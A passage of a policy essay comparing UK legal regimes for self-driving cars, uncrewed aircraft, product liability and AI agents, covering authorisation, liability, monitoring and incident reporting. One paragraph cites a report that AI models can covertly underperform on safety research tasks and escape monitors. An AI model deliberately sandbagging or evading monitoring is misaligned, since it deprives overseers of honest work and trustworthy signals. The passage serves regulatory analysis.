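A personal assistant is harder to assess. In one morning it might rearrange a dental appointment, summarise a tenancy agreement and move the user's savings. If each counts as one task, a mistake with the appointment counts as much as losing the savings. The baseline is also unclear. A solicitor would read the tenancy agreement more carefully than the user, but the user might never have hired one. Interface adds that some harms from agents are intangible, such as violations of rights, and that others, such as misinformation, become visible only on a large scale.

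A safety score for one function of such an assistant could be useful, but a single score for the whole assistant would mean very little. For the bakery's purchasing agent, a regulator could count payments, record how much money went to the wrong account and compare the agent with a careful bookkeeper.

### Does the approach carry over?

One argument for copying the British approach is that a standard based on results does not go out of date when technology changes. This matters more for AI agents than for cars, because a rule about a particular model design could be obsolete within a year. Ministers can also revise the vehicle principles without a new Act, and a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects.

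However, when the department had to turn results into something it could test, it relied on behaviours that most people already associate with good driving. The Highway Code and the driving test had established many of them long before self-driving cars existed. Bookkeepers and nurses have professional standards that could serve a similar purpose for agents that do their work, but there is no equivalent for general assistants.

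Supporters can also argue that monitoring catches faults that appear only after release. Monitoring is easier on the road because crashes are hard to hide. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that after a Waymo taxi collided with a motorbike in south London on 27 June 2026, someone posted a photograph online, and many people treated it as conclusive proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. A single photograph is poor evidence about safety, but the public knew about the collision. By contrast, if an AI agent misreads an email and drops a job applicant from a shortlist, the applicant may never find out.

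Logs would help, but investigators also need to recognise the problem in them. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that AI models can covertly do worse work than they are capable of, and that monitors can miss it.

Updates also make safety harder to check. A record of 600 million safe miles is weaker evidence if the company replaced the driving software halfway through. With agents, the developer can replace the underlying model while the deployer changes the instructions, tools and permissions, so an agent that caused an incident last month may have changed since.

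The case for shared lessons is stronger. Many products use the same few underlying models, so a fault an investigator finds in one product may affect hundreds of others. The main risk is that a published report could show attackers how to exploit a weakness before other companies have fixed it. Reports on faulty brakes seldom raise this concern. Investigators could reduce the risk by warning the companies privately first.

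### The missing authorisation

Interface concedes that self-driving vehicles work in a "somewhat bounded domain", whereas the most autonomous agents take on open-ended tasks. It also acknowledges that the lack of an authorisation system for agents is a crucial difference. It concludes that developers must give users clear information about what their agents can do and how safe they are.

The lack of authorisation would have more serious consequences for a regulator. Under the 2024 Act, ministers use authorisation to designate a responsible company and impose data-sharing duties, and they can suspend it. It also gives them leverage over foreign companies, which must cooperate to keep their cars on British roads. Without authorisation, a regulator of AI agents could publish a safety standard but would need other legal powers to enforce it.

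A regulator could begin by requiring authorisation for narrow, high-risk uses. Interface asks whether its level 5 agents, the most autonomous, should need authorisation in certain high-risk or open-ended contexts. Starting with narrow uses would be closer to the British model, in which ministers authorise a driving feature for particular places and conditions. A regulator could similarly authorise an agent to pay existing suppliers up to £5,000 at a time. Banks could check a public register before giving an agent access to an account, which would work even if the developer were overseas. But a general assistant could avoid the check by logging in to the bank's website as the user.

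Interface also suggests measures that could be introduced before a full authorisation system exists. Besides logs of what agents do, it proposes labels showing when an agent rather than a person has done a task, formal audits of more autonomous agents before release, and registration or certification for the most advanced. It does not specify who would run the register or how an agent would qualify, and its list does not include an independent investigator.

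One respondent to the 2025 call for evidence on self-driving vehicles proposed a national database of incidents and near misses, organised around the safety principles. A similar database for AI agents could fill part of that gap. It could start with a few uses in which harm is easy to define, such as payments. If it also recorded how many payments the agents made and how often human bookkeepers made the same mistakes, a regulator would have the figures it needs to set a benchmark.

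## What UK bodies have proposed for other autonomous systems

Drones and air taxis are the closest parallel to self-driving cars in British law. They can injure bystanders, and all but the lowest-risk flights need official approval. The Law Commission, which helped design the 2024 Act, has also reviewed the law on uncrewed aircraft and published its final report on 20 May 2026. If UK bodies reused the vehicle model anywhere, it would most likely be in aviation.

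### Anyone who can intervene is a pilot

The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) keeps a sharp distinction between piloted and autonomous flight, much as the 2024 Act separates driver assistance from self-driving, but draws it in a different place. Under existing rules, which the Commission wants to retain, a flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. A person who oversees an aircraft flying itself, and can change its course at any time, is its remote pilot even if they never touch the controls. On commercial flights, such as those carrying passengers, the Commission would give that person the responsibilities of the commander in a cockpit.

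Suppose software steers a parcel drone while an employee follows it on a screen with an override button. The employee is the pilot and has a pilot's duties. The user-in-charge of an authorised car can also intervene, since the steering wheel is within reach, but the 2024 Act gives them immunity for how the car drives. They need not watch the road unless the car issues a transition demand.

The choice between these two lines would matter for AI agents because almost all of them have some kind of stop button. Under the aviation definition, nearly all would therefore count as piloted, and users would remain responsible for work they barely watch.

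The Commission keeps the definition for legal clarity and because most respondents to its consultation supported it. It probably also matters that a remote pilot is at work, whereas a motorist may have bought a self-driving car to do something else on the way home. For passenger aircraft, the Commission also recommends that remote pilots hold a licence, stay within an alcohol limit and not fly when unfit through fatigue.

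These rules make it more reasonable to expect vigilance, but professionals' attention drifts too, especially when one person oversees several aircraft. The Commission would allow a remote pilot to be the legal pilot of many aircraft at once if the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the industry's safety regulator, approves. The CAA would set the maximum number case by case. Someone watching ten drones could be responsible for a collision they had only seconds to notice, and a programmer supervising ten coding agents is in a similar position.

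The Commission also leaves open how control should pass between person and machine, which the 2024 Act regulates in detail. It found that the industry had discussed aircraft that switch between piloted and autonomous flight very little, and that there was too little information to write general rules. It recommends that, if the government permits switching, the regulations should specify the conditions for a transfer and who is responsible before, during and after it.

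Some people in the industry expect "flight supervisors" to oversee several automated aircraft at once. The Commission decided against creating a legal role for them because a supervisor who could override the system would already be a remote pilot, and that existing role fits the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It also thought it too early to define the new role for every kind of aircraft. None of these reasons concerns road vehicles. Aviation law already had pilots, licensed operators and a specialist regulator, whereas road law placed most duties on the driver, so Parliament had to create a new role to take them over.

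### What happens when there is no pilot

On a fully autonomous flight, nobody can intervene. The Commission considers the future of such flights too uncertain for a formal recommendation, but it thinks the pilot's responsibilities should broadly pass to the operator, the business that runs the flight. The operator would also be legally responsible for overall safety. It could delegate practical tasks to ground staff, or to a supervisor with no power to intervene in the flight.

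Recommendation 25 covers drones and other aircraft in the CAA's "specific" category, where operators need authorisation for medium-risk flights. Current rules require the operator to assign someone tasks such as avoiding collisions, even though the flight has no pilot. The Commission would instead require the operator to use an aircraft that can itself avoid crewed aircraft, break off a flight that endangers people, and keep away from emergency responders unless it has their permission.

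The 2024 Act places the equivalent burden on the authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer. Both choices make sense, because a delivery company can test several drones and negotiate with their makers, while a family buying a car has to trust someone else's assessment.

A version of recommendation 25 could apply to businesses that use AI agents. The bakery in the earlier example might be allowed to connect an agent to its bank account only if the agent could obey a spending limit and hold any payment to new bank details. The bakery could easily check that the product had these functions, but not how reliably they worked. In aviation, official approval helps to establish reliability. The Commission considers the approval process adequate for simpler AI applications. It says the process may need revisiting for more advanced ones, which it does not expect to be approved for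 at least a decade.

Several other features of the vehicle model have close counterparts in aviation, mostly because aviation had them first. The Commission wants uncrewed aircraft to be as safe as crewed ones, which is a human benchmark like the "careful and competent" driver. Recommendations 26 and 27 would require flight data recorders on autonomous drones and on autonomous passenger aircraft that take off vertically. The recorders would help the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, whose no-blame investigations resemble those under the 2024 Act.

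Aviation does not need an insurer-first scheme like the 2018 Act's either, because victims can claim compensation without proving that a pilot was careless. Under the Montreal Convention 1999, airlines are strictly liable for passengers' deaths and injuries, and British law makes aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. The Commission expects these rules to work for uncrewed aircraft too. Some respondents warned that the minimum compensation for passengers might be too low, but they wanted the treaty updated for all aircraft, not just uncrewed ones.

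The government has until May 2027 to give its full response to the report.

### AI agents and the firms that deploy them

Four regulators have relied on the law they already enforce to cover AI agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Under this approach, an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. For example, a shop that must give a refund cannot use its agent's decision as a reason to refuse.

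The CMA has issued more detailed guidance for businesses. According to *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, the CMA expects people to review an agent's work regularly, including its price information and its handling of refunds. If the agent breaks the rules, the business must correct the problem promptly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

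This approach works reasonably well for a customer who deals with a shop's agent, because the customer knows which shop it was and does not need to find out who built the software. In that respect the shop is like the insurer of a self-driving car, although the customer may still have to argue about whether the shop broke the law.

People who use their own agents are less well protected. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to book a refundable hotel room, and it books a non-refundable one for the wrong week. The hotel has done nothing wrong and will probably keep the money. To recover her loss from the company providing the assistant, she would have to show that it broke its contract or failed to take reasonable care. Like the bakery, she has no insurer-first scheme or public register to rely on.

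The regulators also have less control over which agents reach the market, because companies can launch one without authorisation. On 16 November the DRCF members wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that launch personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

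Loosemore adds that, to his knowledge, nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent might fill in a benefits form wrongly and leave the claimant without money or with an overpayment to repay. Consumer regulators are not mainly responsible for such mistakes.

### Software as a product

The Law Commission's *Product liability* project is also reviewing the liability of companies whose products cause harm. Its consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes that software and AI systems should count as products even when customers download them. This would settle the doubt about whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software delivered over the air.

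The 1987 Act already imposes strict liability, but victims have more to prove than under the 2018 Act. Someone injured by a household robot must show that the robot caused the injury and that it was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. For cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, the Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, under which the court would treat the robot as defective unless the other side proved that it was not. The Commission also proposes a mechanism for sharing risk.

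Much would depend on how courts interpret "exceptional". Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model produced a particular output, so a court might find the difficulty exceptional in most AI cases, or in very few because it is so common.

The proposals could also improve the vehicle regime. If the law treated driving software as a product and insurers could rely on the presumption, they might recover money from manufacturers more often, which would shift more of the cost to the companies that wrote the software.

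The Commission proposes adding online marketplaces, fulfilment companies and the UK representatives of producers to the list of those who may be liable, which might also make it easier for victims to identify someone in Britain to sue. Naming an authorised self-driving entity partly serves the same purpose. Unlike that entity, these companies would not have to keep an AI system safe throughout its life or answer to a regulator for what it does.

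Claims under the 1987 Act normally expire ten years after the product is supplied. The Commission proposes restarting that period when a producer substantially modifies the product, and extending it to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. An AI developer that replaced the model behind an assistant might restart the ten-year period, though courts would have to decide which updates were substantial.

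The Commission also proposes compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, which might help a family whose assistant deleted their photographs. Its list of key proposals does not include purely financial loss, so the bakery whose agent sent £40,000 to a stranger would probably still receive no compensation.

Another review may consider some financial losses. In the October 2026 Budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The work will build on the product liability review. Cyberattacks can cause large financial losses without injuring anyone. The hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, for example, cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. But the Budget commitment is a single bullet point, and the government has not said whether it wants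 to let victims sue, impose new duties on software companies, or both.

The table compares the vehicle statutes with the three other approaches.

| Feature | Self-driving vehicles | Uncrewed aircraft (proposed) | Product liability (proposed) | AI agents (current approach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the victim | The insurer pays first | The airline or aircraft owner, without proof of fault | The producer or another listed business, if the product is defective | Depends on contract, negligence and consumer law |
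| Company responsible to a regulator | The company that sought authorisation | The operator | None | The organisation that offers or deploys the agent |
| Position of the person using it | Immune from prosecution for how the car drives | Is the pilot if able to intervene | No new immunity | No special immunity |
| Safety standard | Careful and competent human drivers | As safe as crewed flight | What people are generally entitled to expect | The existing rules of each regulator |
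| Finding out what went wrong | Data-sharing duties and no-blame inspectors | Flight recorders and no-blame investigators | A presumption of defect in exceptionally difficult cases | Reviews by the business, and regulators' ordinary powers |

### Rules for each sector or for AI in general

Parliament could continue to pass separate laws for particular uses of AI, or it could make rules for AI agents in every sector. Separate laws can draw on a sector's existing expertise. Aviation has accident records, trained investigators and an agreed idea of good piloting, so the Law Commission could recommend fairly small changes.

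Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems Regulations have also required operators of essential services, such as electricity and water, to report serious incidents to their regulators. This could include an outage caused by an AI agent. The duty is narrower than the monitoring planned for self-driving vehicles because it applies only after a serious disruption, whereas the vehicle inspectors can also examine near misses.

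Writing a separate law for each sector would take a long time. The Law Commissions began reviewing vehicle law in 2018, and the core of the 2024 Act is still not in force. The Law Commission spent three years on aviation and left much of the law on fully autonomous flight for later. General-purpose agents also move between sectors. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming platform, which could involve all four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) at once. With self-driving cars, the transport secretary can deal with most problems alone.

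Since 2022, UK governments have mostly asked existing regulators to deal with AI where people use it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a July 2025 paper on British AI regulation, proposes a flexible regulator, working from broad principles, to oversee the development of the most advanced AI. This regulator could examine a powerful model once, before hundreds of businesses built products on it. The paper separately calls for an updated legal framework for AI agents.

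In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for new AI legislation. The committee found that current law does not reflect the complexity of an AI system's life cycle, according to *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation* (So, 2026). *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers.

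A duty on developers might help the bakery, which probably has no claim against the company that built the underlying model. But the duty would be weaker than the one on an authorised self-driving entity. Due diligence normally means taking reasonable steps to find and prevent harm, whereas the entity must ensure that its car keeps passing the self-driving test. The weaker duty may be the only realistic one for a developer that does not know whether customers will use its model to pay invoices or teach children.

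Not everyone thinks Britain needs new rules. The law firm Bristows reports in *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* that the CMA does not currently favour sweeping changes, which it thinks could be "heavy-handed". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers the common law flexible enough to deal with harm caused by AI. It expects courts to adapt existing principles by analogy, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. That may be right for large commercial disputes, but courts can only adapt the law when someone brings a case, and few people will pay lawyers and software experts to recover the price of a hotel room.

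The Law Commission's work combines the two approaches. Its aviation report deals with pilots, operators and flight recorders, but leaves defective AI to the product liability review because it raises the same questions in every sector. Parliament could divide the rules for AI agents similarly, with general duties for developers and separate authorisation for uses such as making payments. It would still have to decide who regulates general-purpose personal assistants.
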